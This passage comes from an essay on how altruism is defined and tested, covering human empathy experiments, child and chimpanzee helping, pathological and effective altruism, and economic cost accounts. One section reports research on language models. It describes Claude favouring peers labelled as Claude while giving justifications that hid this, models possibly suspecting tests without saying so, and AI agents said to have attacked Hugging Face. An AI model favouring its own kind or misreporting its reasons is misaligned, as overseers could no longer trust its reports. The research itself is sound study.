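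The evidence from the Janet experiment is weaker than it once looked. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated it with 280 undergraduates and a preregistered plan. The instructions mostly changed students' reports of empathy and of being judged as intended, but neither the empathy instructions nor the secrecy significantly affected how much students helped. Students who felt more empathy did, however, help more.

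This also counts against the disapproval hypothesis, which implies that secrecy should have reduced helping among students who felt empathy. But the main reason for favoring the altruistic explanation in 1986 was that *inducing* empathy increased helping even in secret, and the replication did not reproduce that effect. The remaining correlation between empathy and helping might exist because generally helpful people also report more empathy. McCauley and colleagues call the replication partly successful and say it remains unclear when taking another person's perspective leads people to help.

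### Other explanations of the same results

Batson's group also tested another egoistic explanation, that people who feel empathy help because they look forward to sharing the recipient's joy when things improve. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on this idea. In one, only some people expected to hear how a young woman was doing if they helped her. If anticipated joy were the motive, the promise of news should have affected whether people who felt empathy helped. In the other two, people chose whether to receive an update on someone in need after learning that the chance of good news was 20%, 50% or 80%. None of the three experiments gave the pattern this explanation implies. In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed that people help those with whom they feel merged, which raises the separate question of who counts as another.

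By 2011 Batson thought he had eliminated every known egoistic explanation. He tentatively accepted the empathy-altruism hypothesis, quoting Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after one eliminates the impossible must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, partly because he had not ruled out fear of divine punishment. Many people believe that God watches them even when no one else does and may punish them for refusing to help, so they would not expect a sealed envelope to hide a refusal from God. If they also expect a harsher punishment for ignoring someone they feel empathy for, fear of God would produce the same results as altruism in both the Elaine and the Janet experiments. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the experiments with people who do not believe in such a God.

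Even if every egoistic explanation failed, that would not show that help is altruistically motivated. People might help because they ultimately want to uphold a moral principle, a motive Batson calls principlism. He wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence for or against it. Doris and his co-authors think the problem is wider than he recognised, since people may also want to comply with any of the countless norms of their culture for its own sake. Existing experiments do little to distinguish someone who takes Elaine's shocks because a decent person would do so from someone who simply wants Elaine's pain to stop.

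Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett (2015) suggest that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping brought rewards in the past. Such a habit can persist when there is no longer anything to gain. So helping without a reward doesn't by itself show that people are acting from concern.

Studies of young children raise a similar problem. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Nobody needs to ask or reward them, and some evidence suggests that rewards make them less inclined to help later. Children this young are probably not managing their reputations, which makes one egoistic explanation less likely. But adults may have already rewarded them for helping in the past, and these experiments exclude fewer rival explanations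 than Batson's do.

According to the encyclopedia, Batson has made a strong case against several forms of egoism but has not shown that altruism exists. This seems right. There is good evidence against the wish to escape discomfort as the motive for helping, especially given the experiment by Stocks and colleagues. The evidence against fear of disapproval as the motive is more mixed after the 2024 replication, and researchers have hardly begun to test altruism against explanations based on principles, norms and habits.

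### Apparent concern between language models

Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about large language models, which now often work alongside other AI systems. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether these models treat one another as beings that can be better or worse off. They define welfare regard as a tendency to consider how one's actions may help or harm beings that might have a welfare, out of concern for those beings themselves rather than for their usefulness to others. They classify it as a form of altruism, citing Kraut's encyclopedia entry. Like the standard account, their definition depends on the helper's motive and does not require the helper to sacrifice anything.

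Five models (GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were tested in seven settings where one model could show regard for another. The table describes the four main settings.

| Role of the helper | Situation | What counted as regard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A model working under the helper receives abusive comments on its code | Comforting it or reporting the abuse | Claude gave comfort most often and Grok almost never; no model reported the abuse in more than 10% of trials |
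| Coworker | The helper's jobs fill a shared computing queue, so another model cannot run its own | Giving up places in the queue | Grok was the most willing, followed by GPT |
| Peer | Another model posts that it is struggling with a mathematical proof | Giving comfort or offering practical help | Kimi gave comfort most often; Gemini offered practical help most often, in 29% of sessions |
| Researcher | A user asks the helper to build an experiment that might harm another model's welfare | Raising concerns, refusing or adding protections | Claude did the most and Gemini almost nothing |

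The other three settings were two variants of the coworker role and one in which the helper monitored conversations between other models. Across all seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard an average of 38% of the time, and the other models averaged between 27% and 32%. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Scores also differed widely between settings, and Grok had the second-lowest average but the highest score in two of the seven.

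We can learn little about motive from these rates, just as we can learn little about why people give to charity from how many do. What makes the rates change is more informative. Cassel and colleagues examined this most closely in Claude.

Claude could continue with its own task or abandon it to help a struggling peer. The researchers wrote five versions of the peer's message, ranging from no distress to extreme distress. Claude kept to its own task when the peer expressed no distress or moderate distress, but was extremely likely to help when the distress was high.

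Claude could intervene when one model was treating another harshly, but the researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it did. In three of six such conversations, this number affected whether Claude intervened. In those three, it always intervened when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. The cost of intervening fell on the participants in the unreviewed conversations, not on Claude.

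In the researcher role, Claude received requests to experiment on 66 models. It tended to express more concern about larger models (rank correlation 0.86), and a model's size predicted Claude's concern better than the model's ability did. When asked to make a false promise to a very small model, Claude wrote that lying to it "isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

In a setting where models shared resources, the researchers changed the name Claude saw for the other model, but not the model itself. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when it was labelled Opus 4.8, and to Opus 4.8 in 15% of cases when it was labelled GPT-5.5. The recipient's actual identity made no significant difference.

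The effect of model size counts against the explanation that Claude objects only out of a general aversion to anything that resembles harm. That aversion should have made it object equally to the same experiment on a small model and on a large one. The effect fits better with Claude treating larger models as more likely to have welfare, but it also fits with Claude having learned from human writing that people worry more about large models, and repeating that attitude.

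The effect of distress is harder to interpret, because a helper who cared about the recipient would respond to it, but so would a system that avoids distressing text or follows human conventions about comforting people. The effect of the name fits an altruistic interpretation least well, since a peer does not need resources less when it is labeled GPT. Cassel and colleagues point out that Claude might have reasons to trust other Claude models more, but trust would be a different motive from concern for their welfare.

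A model's explanation of why it helped is no more reliable than Lincoln's. When Claude shared with a peer that appeared as Claude, it justified this as efficient in 76% of sessions. When it kept resources from a peer with another name, it said in 87% of sessions that it needed to focus on its task. It usually did not mention the peer's identity, although the experiment shows that its choice depended on it.

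Cassel and colleagues therefore warn that they measure only *apparent* welfare regard. The behaviour could come from a general habit of being helpful, an assumption that the models share a goal, or a sense of belonging to one larger self. They also raise the last possibility about the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026. The models may also have suspected that they were in a test. They mentioned this in less than 1% of transcripts, but they could have suspected it without saying so.

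### Changing how much a model gives

Economic games offer a simpler measure of giving. In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Experimenters can ask a language model to play and then change its internal workings, which they could not do with the students who watched Elaine.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small language model. They looked for a pattern in its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, that distinguishes altruistic responses from selfish ones. They proceeded in four steps:

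1. They used another model to write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and volunteering. They put each dilemma to Qwen with five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged selfishness.
2. A further model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how altruistic each response was, from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less.
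3. They recorded the average activations for each response at the 20th of the network's 28 layers. Subtracting the selfish activations from the altruistic ones, and averaging over all the pairs, gave them a vector *x*, a direction from selfish towards altruistic responses.
4. While Qwen was playing the games, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations *a* at the same layer:

*a*(new) = *a* + β*x*

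The number β sets how strongly the change pushes the model towards altruistic responses, or away from them if β is negative.

The vector affects what Qwen chooses as well as how it explains its choices. In the dictator game, Qwen gave an average of $15 without the vector and up to $55, more than half of what it had, with β = 3. Its explanations used the word "utility" an average of 1.5 times per response at β = −3. At β = 3 that average was 0.02, and Qwen wrote more about kindness.

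Qwen's words and choices did not always change together, so judging it only by its words would have been misleading. In another game, Qwen had caused the other player to lose $100 and could decide how much to pay in compensation. As β rose from 0 to 5, the altruism rating of its responses tripled, but the amount it offered rose by only half. Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness. In a game about trusting someone who had previously betrayed the model, pushing it towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving, but it sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent around $30 as a cautious first step.

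Pushing Qwen away from altruism had a weaker and less regular effect. Below β = −2, its offers in the dictator game even increased. Sun and Zhang infer that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. The model's responses also became less coherent at extreme values of β, so the results there are less reliable.

The experiment doesn't establish that the vector represents the model's concern for others. Sun and Zhang described altruistic responses as ones that emphasise benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker, without expecting anything in return. This description combines benefit, cost and motive, so the vector could reflect any of them. It could also represent a generous character that the model plays when instructed to. The experiment used one small model in games without repeated interaction, and GPT-4.1-mini rated both the responses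 used to build the vector and those used to test it.

### Which motives the experiments can identify

The human experiments support claims about people's motives in particular kinds of situation. When people feel empathy for a stranger and can easily walk away, the wish to end their own discomfort does not seem to explain why so many of them help. Researchers could reach this result without observing any helper's thoughts directly.

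The experiments do not show which participants were altruists. Each student made one choice in one condition, and a student who took Elaine's place might have done so from compassion, duty or fear of God. Mendonca Junior's complaint therefore applies more strongly to attempts to judge one person's motive for one act than to attempts to find out whether people are ever moved by concern for others.

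The experiments on language models support the claims that Claude's sharing depends on the name it is shown and that Qwen's giving depends on a particular direction in its activations. These findings can help predict what a model will do, but they do not show that it has an ultimate desire for another's good. Whether language models have desires in the relevant sense at all is a further question.

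A closer counterpart to the Elaine experiment would give a model an easy way to escape, such as muting a distressed peer's messages while the peer remained stuck. A model that only avoids distressing text should mute the messages and return to its work, whereas one concerned about the peer should still help. A model that helped might still be following a norm or a habit from its training, as a human helper might. The Janet experiment would be harder to adapt because it depends on convincing the helper that nobody will ever know what it chose, which a language model has good reason to doubt.

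## Altruism as benefit to others

Motives are hard to observe, but it is often easy to see whether help did any good. Some definitions therefore depend only on the benefit. The least demanding is what the philosopher Grant Ramsey calls helping altruism, which requires only that someone other than the helper benefits. The recipient's benefit *b* must be greater than zero, but the helper's net cost *c* can take any value. *Can altruism be unified?* discusses helping altruism alongside biological and psychological altruism.

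The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* finds plausible Ramsey's claim that the primatologist Frans de Waal and the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello use "altruism" to mean benefiting others. This description fits them only in part. In *What Do Children and Chimpanzees Reveal About Human Altruism?*, Warneken (2013) says that he uses "altruistic" to describe the motivation behind an act, which must aim at a concrete benefit to another individual. He can observe the benefit in an experiment, and he infers the aim from it.

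### Why researchers on infants and animals look at benefits

Defining altruism by benefit is useful in studies of toddlers and chimpanzees, who cannot explain their motives, because an experimenter can record whether the other individual got what it needed. Cost is less useful in this research, because handing someone a dropped pen takes very little energy and nobody can measure its effect on a child's lifetime reproduction.

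Some experiments deliberately remove the cost of helping. Warneken and Tomasello (2009), in *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees*, describe one in which a chimpanzee can pull either of two ropes. One rope brings a piece of food each to the chimpanzee and a bystander, and the other brings food only to the chimpanzee. The chimpanzees chose at random, whether or not there was a bystander. In a version for children, 18-month-olds also chose at random, but 25-month-olds more often chose the rope that fed the adult as well. Neither rope costs the puller anything, so if altruism required a cost, no choice in this experiment could be altruistic. The concept of helping altruism lets researchers study whether an animal takes another's gain into account separately from how much it would give up.

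Chimpanzees do help in other situations. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward and whether or not helping was costly. In another experiment, a chimpanzee could release a chain to let an unrelated groupmate through a door to food. Chimpanzees released the chain more often when the groupmate was trying that door than when the groupmate was absent or trying a different one.

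Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, avoid the word "altruism" because different disciplines use it differently. They define prosocial behaviour as voluntary, intentional behaviour that results in a benefit for another. They leave cost out of the definition partly because researchers sometimes confuse the time or energy an act takes with a loss of reproductive fitness.

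Their definition also excludes failed attempts. A toddler who tries to hand an adult a pen but drops it out of reach does not count as behaving prosocially. This would be odd as a judgment of the toddler's character, but it makes observations easier to compare, because researchers don't have to guess what an infant or animal was trying to do.

### Benefits by accident

Taken literally, helping altruism includes a bus passenger who accidentally leaves behind a book that a stranger then enjoys. Schefczyk and Peacock think it implausible to call this altruistic, because the passenger was merely inattentive. They say the same of people who help others only because they have misunderstood the situation.

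They cite a 1995 experiment in which the economist James Andreoni tested how much of people's cooperation in laboratory games came from kindness and how much from confusion. He had students choose how much to contribute to a common fund, and paid them by their rank among the players instead of by how much they earned in the game. Under this rule, contributing cannot leave the group as a whole better paid, so students who contribute anyway have probably misunderstood the rules.

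Accidents are a problem in animal research too. Kopp and colleagues imagine that a piece of fruit falls from one animal's hand and another animal, sitting below, eats it. To decide whether this was sharing, an observer would want to know whether the first animal had noticed the other or responded to a request. It also helps to see whether the behaviour changes with the recipient. Researchers who studied gorillas treated the dropping of food as intentional because it depended on which other gorillas were present. Adult marmosets are more likely to offer food to the same youngsters when it is hard to get than when it is easy to reach. We would not expect accidents to follow the recipient's needs in this way.

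Experimenters use a similar check with toddlers, in which an adult either drops a pen by accident or throws it down on purpose. A child who simply enjoys fetching things should pick it up in both cases, but a child who wants to help should do so mainly when the adult dropped it by accident.

These checks provide evidence about intention, which is easier to establish than an ultimate desire. A toddler may clearly intend to return the pen even if we are unsure why she wants to. If the definition of helping altruism also requires intention, it excludes the case of the book on the bus without settling the dispute over egoism.

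### Angry punishment that helps a group

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied a harder case in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). Their game worked as follows:

1. Four players each received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common project.
2. Each unit in the project paid 0.4 units to every player. The contributor therefore lost 0.6 units on each unit, while the other three gained 1.2 between them.
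3. The players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the person punished.
4. The players then joined new groups, in which they never met the same person again.

Before any punishment, each player ends with 32 units if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider among three full contributors ends with 44, while the contributors end with 24 each. A player who punishes him cannot gain from it, because only strangers will benefit if he contributes more in future. Many players punished free riders anyway, and contributions were much higher when punishment was possible.

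The punishment costs the punisher money and benefits the free rider's later partners, so it meets the definition of behavioural altruism. Fehr and Gächter suggested that negative emotions such as anger motivated the punishment.

If altruism requires intention as well as benefit, whether the angry player's punishment is altruistic depends on what she was trying to do. If she wants the free rider to contribute next time, she intends the benefit to his later partners, even if she is angry. If she only wants him to suffer, their gain is a by-product, like the stranger's enjoyment of the book. Kopp and colleagues count punishment by third parties as prosocial when it enforces behaviour that benefits the group, but since they exclude accidental benefits, they should not count pure revenge.

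Researchers could distinguish these aims by letting players punish a free rider who will never find out that he was punished. Someone who wants revenge may still pay to reduce his earnings, but someone who wants to change his behaviour has no reason to.

Punishment can benefit later partners and still leave the players as a whole worse off. Each unit spent on punishment reduces the players' total earnings by four units, one from the punisher and three from the person punished. Each extra unit contributed to the project adds only 0.6 to total earnings, since it costs one unit and pays out 1.6. The players as a whole therefore break even only if the punished player and others who fear punishment contribute nearly seven extra units for every unit spent on punishment.

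### What the helper had reason to expect

An attempt to help can fail through bad luck, or because it never had a chance of succeeding. Suppose a man searches a burning house for a child who, unknown to him, has already escaped. He benefits nobody, but most people would call his act altruistic. Schefczyk and Peacock's condition allows for this because it doesn't require an actual benefit, only that the helper had sufficiently good reasons to believe that the act would benefit others.

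They require more than good intentions, as their example of someone giving a student a lucky mascot before an exam shows. Even if the giver insists that the mascot has improved her own marks many times, they do not regard the gift as a serious attempt to help. The man searching the burning house also acted on a false belief, but his attempt counts because he had good reasons for that belief.

The table compares the three kinds of benefit. It assumes that the mascot has no effect on the exam.

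| Act | Actual benefit | Intended benefit | Reasonably expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a book on the bus by mistake, which a stranger enjoys | Yes | No | No |
| Giving a student a lucky mascot | No | Yes | No |
| Searching a burning house for a child who has already escaped | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buying a lottery ticket, in the hope of winning, when the proceeds go to charity | Yes | No | Yes |

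Schefczyk and Peacock use the lottery ticket to show that a reasonably expected benefit to others is not sufficient for altruism. The buyer knows that she will probably lose her money and that charities will gain, but she is trying to win. If she wanted to help the charities, she could give to them directly. Schefczyk and Peacock therefore also require that the helper aim to benefit someone else.

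Their wording causes difficulty when help is unlikely to succeed. A swimmer who has one chance in ten of saving a drowning man has no good reason to believe that she *will* save him, but her attempt is surely serious. We can deal with this by asking whether the expected benefit is positive:

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h* > 0

Here *p* is the probability of success, *g* is the recipient's gain if the attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm to him if it fails. If *p* is 0.1, *g* is 100 and *h* is 5, the expected benefit is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so the swimmer meets the condition.

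The condition must also specify whose knowledge counts. For centuries, doctors bled patients because they believed it would cure them. Their reasons were poor by present standards, but many were following the best medical teaching they had. It seems fairer to judge helpers by the evidence available to them, because otherwise much of the sincere medical care in the past would not count as altruistic.

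A defender of the motive account can object that Schefczyk and Peacock confuse concern with good judgement. The woman with the mascot may care about the student as much as any tutor does, and be wrong only about how to help. The objection seems right if we want to know what moved her. But their condition is more useful for choosing whom to trust with someone's welfare, because it excludes people who care but make no effort to find out what works.

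### Well-meant help that does harm

Pfattheicher and colleagues use "helicopter parenting" as an example of help that backfires. Parents who constantly solve their child's problems may mean well and still do harm. They behave prosocially on definitions based on intention, but not on those based on actual benefit. If the test is what benefit they could reasonably expect, the answer may change over time. A mother who has just started helping her son with homework may have good reason to think it will benefit him, but she has much less after two teachers have warned her that he can no longer work alone.

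In a 2013 article, *Concepts and implications of altruism bias and pathological altruism*, the engineer Barbara Oakley applied the term "pathological altruism" to attempts to promote others' welfare that instead cause harm an outside observer would judge reasonably foreseeable. If a man keeps giving money to his brother, although anyone could see that the brother is gambling it away and sinking further into debt, his help is pathological in Oakley's sense. It would not be pathological if the brother had hidden the gambling well, because the harm would not have been reasonably foreseeable.

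Oakley calls an attempt to help pathological altruism when an observer could have foreseen that it would do more harm than good. In such cases the helper usually had no good reason to expect a benefit, which Schefczyk and Peacock require for altruism. On their account, then, most pathological altruism is not altruism. Oakley's term makes sense only if a sincere attempt to help is enough to count as altruism.

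Once people know a harm happened, they tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. An observer applying Oakley's test should therefore consider only what the helper could have known at the time.

Kraut holds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that harmful help can be altruistic and still wrong. He adds that the recipient, like the helper, may mistakenly believe that the help is beneficial. A patient may be grateful for a remedy that is slowly making her worse, so her gratitude does not prove that she has benefited.

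### Whose standard of benefit

If the patient can be wrong about whether she has benefited, we need another way to decide, and researchers do not agree on one. Pfattheicher and colleagues report that "welfare" can mean reproductive fitness, psychological well-being or resources such as money. The gambler's brother increases the gambler's resources, at least briefly, but makes his life worse.

The definition of benefit matters most for paternalistic help, which interferes with a person's choices for his own good. Suppose a man with heart disease wants to go on smoking, and his daughter throws away his cigarettes. Whether she has benefited him could depend on what he wants, how his life feels to him, or what is good for him regardless of what he thinks.

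If benefit means getting what one wants, the daughter seems to have harmed her father. But a person's immediate aim may rest on a mistake. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a man about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe. Mill thought we may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river.

Even toddlers can make a similar distinction. In a 2009 experiment that Warneken describes, a toy was moved from one box to another while an adult was away. When the adult returned and struggled to open the empty box, toddlers opened the box with the toy in it. If the adult had instead watched the toy being moved, they were more likely to help him open the empty box, perhaps because they thought he must want something else. They seem to have been helping him get what he wanted, even when that meant opening a different box from the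 one he was trying to open.

The smoker is a harder case because he knows the risk. We could ask what he would want if he were calm, fully informed and free of his addiction. He might then want to stop smoking, in which case the daughter's act would count as a benefit. But the more we correct his wishes, the less they are his own, and the easier it becomes for a helper to attribute her own preferences to him.

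If benefit depends on experience, the daughter helps her father as long as the extra years of life bring him more happiness than he loses by giving up smoking. His objection matters only insofar as it affects how he feels. Some comforting lies also count as benefits by this standard. Suppose a nurse falsely tells a dying man that his estranged son has forgiven him. The man dies happier, so on this view the lie benefits him, even though he wanted to be forgiven and was not.

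Kraut prefers to judge benefit by the correct theory of well-being, which the recipient may reject. A Stoic may deny that physical pain is bad for him. Kraut replies that the Stoic is wrong on any plausible theory, so someone who relieves his pain out of concern for him acts altruistically. Kraut also describes a woman who studies philosophy because she finds its problems deep and important. She would think it strange to say that she does it for her own good, but her friends may believe that it enriches her life and help her for that reason.

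Kraut's friends of philosophy help the woman do what she already wants to do. The same standard is more troubling when the helper uses force. A religious persecutor may believe that forced conversion will save people from eternal suffering. On the motive account, he may be an altruist, since he wants their good as he understands it. If altruism requires an actual benefit, whether he is an altruist depends on whether his theology is true.

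If the right theory counts health as part of well-being, the daughter may have benefited her father by throwing away his cigarettes, but it does not follow that she was entitled to do so. In Kraut's example, a mother keeps her advice to herself out of respect for her adult son's independence, which suggests that a person can have good reason not to provide a benefit. If making one's own decisions is itself part of well-being, the daughter's interference also made her father worse off in one way, and we must subtract that loss from the benefit to his health.

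These disagreements rarely affect the experiments on toddlers. An adult who reaches for a dropped pen wants it, is pleased to get it and is better off with it, so handing it over counts as a benefit by every standard. Helping is harder for toddlers when the need is less obvious. Warneken reports that children between 18 and 24 months were more likely to hand over an object someone was reaching for than to bring a blanket to someone who was shivering. In the rope experiment, the 25-month-olds favoured the option that also fed the adult only when she had said she wanted the food.

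### Doing the most good

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, defined effective altruism as a project that uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and uses the findings to try to improve the world. He tentatively understands "the good" as well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally.

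MacAskill's project goes further than Schefczyk and Peacock's condition that a benefit be reasonably expected. Suppose a donor has 1,000 pounds and good evidence that one charity would use it to produce 10 units of well-being and another would produce 50. Giving to either charity would meet Schefczyk and Peacock's condition, but only giving to the second would follow from MacAskill's project, because he asks how much good the donor could do elsewhere with the same money.

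MacAskill's definition does not require sacrifice. In *Doing Good Better* (2015), he uses "altruism" to mean simply improving other people's lives, and he is happy to apply the word to someone who does this while living comfortably. This meaning is close to helping altruism. His 2019 definition also does not specify how much money or time people ought to give.

Critics can object that this is no longer a definition of altruism. An analyst might spend her career comparing charities, and donate according to the evidence, because she enjoys the problems and wants her colleagues' respect. She could take part fully in MacAskill's project without losing anything or caring about the recipients for their own sake. A nurse who spends her free evenings with one lonely patient, without asking whether she could do more good elsewhere, would not be taking part in the project, yet most people would think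 her more altruistic than the analyst.

The definition does not require the person helped to be someone else, because if everyone's well-being counts equally, the helper's own counts too. She could in principle do the most good by spending money on herself, if she would gain the most from it. This is unlikely for a donor in a rich country, since the same money usually does much more for someone very poor.

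MacAskill can answer that he is defining a project and need not explain what makes each act within it altruistic. Many people who join may also care deeply about those they help. This is a fair defence of the definition for its own purpose, but it means that we cannot tell from someone's part in effective altruism whether she is an altruist in any of the other senses. A critic who says that a rich donor is no altruist because she will never miss the money is assuming that altruism must cost the helper something, and has not shown that her gift did less good.

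## Whether altruism must cost the helper something

Experimental economists state the critic's assumption explicitly. Fehr and Fischbacher, quoted by Pfattheicher and colleagues, define altruism as "costly acts that confer economic benefits on other individuals". This definition of behavioural altruism supports the critic less than he might expect, because it includes a gift from a rich donor who will never miss the money. She still has less than if she had kept it.

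### How economists count the cost

Schefczyk and Peacock calculate the helper's net cost relative to the helper's best alternative, and they count later returns but not warm glow, the good feeling that comes from helping. Each of these rules can change whether an act counts as altruistic.

Suppose a plumber has a free Saturday morning. She could take an emergency job that pays 120 pounds and uses 20 pounds of materials, for a profit of 100 pounds. Instead she repairs an elderly neighbour's boiler for 40 pounds, using parts that cost her 10. She ends the morning 30 pounds richer than she started, but 70 pounds poorer than if she had taken the other job. The table shows how her gains and losses change with later events.

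| What happens | Her gain from the repair | Her net cost *c* |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour pays her | 30 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| His recommendation later brings her 50 pounds of extra profit | 80 | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| The recommendation brings her 90 pounds instead of 50 | 120 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| She also enjoys having helped, and would have paid 80 pounds for the feeling | No change | No change |

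The repair is behaviourally altruistic in the first two rows but not in the third, where it earns her more than anything else she could have done. The rule about later returns also excludes what the biologist Robert Trivers called reciprocal altruism, in which the helper eventually gets back more than she gave.

That rule is hard to apply outside a laboratory. If it covers a lifetime, nobody can know on Saturday whether the repair was altruistic, because a recommendation two years later could turn the loss into a profit. Pfattheicher and colleagues note that economists usually count costs over a short period, such as a single situation. This suits an experiment in which people collect their money and go home, but whether the plumber's repair was altruistic then depends on when we stop counting.

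Ignoring pleasure causes a different problem, because if only goods, services and resources count, pain should not count either. The students who offered to take Elaine's electric shocks would have lost hardly any money, yet most people would say that they were willing to bear a high cost. It would be better to leave out only the helper's feelings about having helped. The pain of the shocks is then a cost, and the satisfaction of sparing Elaine does not reduce it.

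### Expecting a loss and suffering one

Kraut's strong sense of altruism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also involves a loss, but unlike behavioural altruism, it depends on what the helper believes she will lose, and it measures the loss in well-being. If a woman gives away 100 pounds and expects the warm glow to leave her happier on balance, her gift is behaviourally altruistic but not altruistic in the strong sense.

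Taken literally, the strong sense also covers a smoker who lights a cigarette knowing it is bad for him. Kraut presumably means that the person must also be acting at least partly for someone else's good, as in the weak sense.

One form of psychological egoism accepts weak altruism and rejects strong altruism. Kraut describes it as the view that people sometimes help others for those others' sake, but never when they foresee being worse off themselves. Someone who holds this view can accept that most everyday kindness is altruistic. To refute it, we would need a helper who knowingly accepted a loss.

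A man who gives away a theatre ticket he is too ill to use loses nothing, although his motive is as pure as any other helper's. A defender of the cost condition might count the two minutes he spends phoning the box office as a cost. But if two minutes are enough, the condition excludes hardly anything. If they are not, we have to say how large the cost must be, and any figure seems arbitrary.

Schefczyk and Peacock describe the opposite case, in which a woman risks her safety to help someone out of a burning house and he unexpectedly gives her a reward that outweighs the risk and effort. The behavioural definition counts later returns, so it implies that the rescue was not altruistic. Schefczyk and Peacock reject this verdict because she could not have counted on the reward. They replace actual cost with a *reasonable expectation of cost*, which requires the helper to reasonably expect a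 net cost. The helper must also aim to benefit someone else and have good reason to believe that she will.

| Case | Behavioural altruism | Weak sense | Strong sense | Schefczyk and Peacock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plumber helps out of concern, expecting to be worse off, and is | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man gives up a theatre ticket he cannot use | No, or barely | Yes | No, or barely | No, or barely |
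| A woman rescues a stranger out of concern and unexpectedly profits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A plumber does cheap repairs only to attract customers, who never come | Yes | No | No | No |

The last case is the strongest objection to defining altruism only by actual cost and actual benefit, because a failed business plan would then be altruistic.

Batson accepts that altruists may benefit from helping, but only if they do not intend to. Schefczyk and Peacock allow the helper to want something for herself as well, as long as her expected costs are greater than her expected benefits. In their example, a friend abroad asks for help with a family dispute, which would mean taking a week off work. The helper at first thinks this is too much to give up, but she decides to go after considering that she would also see a new country and become a better negotiator.

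They call these attractions a "self-regarding top-up" and hold that the more of it a helper needs, the lower her degree of altruism. Suppose the week costs the equivalent of 1,000 pounds. A helper who needs attractions worth 200 pounds is willing to bear a net cost of 800, while one who needs 900 is willing to bear only 100. Both act altruistically, but the first to a much higher degree.

### When people do what they most prefer

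If people always choose what they most prefer, it can seem that nothing they choose ever costs them anything. Suppose that *U* measures how strongly the plumber prefers each option, all things considered, and not how much money it brings her. Whatever she chooses then has at least as high a *U* as any alternative, so

*c* = *U*(best alternative) − *U*(act) ≤ 0.

A woman who helps someone by repairing a boiler when she could have earned another 70 pounds must have preferred the repair to the money. If cost is measured by preference, no chosen act could be costly, and altruism that required a cost would be impossible by definition. Behavioural economists avoid this result by measuring cost in goods and money, but that does not settle whether a helper who did what she preferred made a sacrifice.

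The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave an answer in *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her welfare, summarise her view of what ought to be done and describe her actual choices. These three things can differ. If the plumber considered more than her own welfare, she may have chosen the repair even though the other job would have been better for her. In that case, *U* cannot measure both her choices and her welfare.

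Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing sympathy and commitment from narrow self-interest. A person has *sympathy* when someone else's fortunes affect her own welfare. She acts from *commitment* when she chooses an option she believes is worse for her than another available one. For example, a man who feels ill when he hears about torture has sympathy, while a man who feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to help stop it has commitment.

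Sen thought that acting from sympathy was in an important sense egoistic, because the helper gains from the other person's relief. This conclusion seems too quick. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay, one that is only a feeling and one that motivates action. A woman may feel pain at a friend's illness and look after him, but not in order to end her own pain.

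One of Sen's examples shows why we cannot tell from a choice alone whether it cost the chooser anything. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. The first boy has indeed lost nothing if he would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would enjoy the other's pleasure. But his annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners, at a cost to himself.

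Commitment explains how a person can willingly choose a loss, but it is not the same as altruism. The borrower who returns a book on the promised day, although she would rather finish it, acts from commitment, not from concern for the owner. Clavien and Chapuisat say that preferences, as economists use the term, are weak indicators of motive. We need to know why the plumber preferred the repair before we can say whether she was an altruist in the psychological sense.

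### Warm glow and impure altruism

Whereas behavioural economists leave warm glow out of the account, James Andreoni built it into a model of giving. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), a donor's utility has three components:

*U* = *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*)

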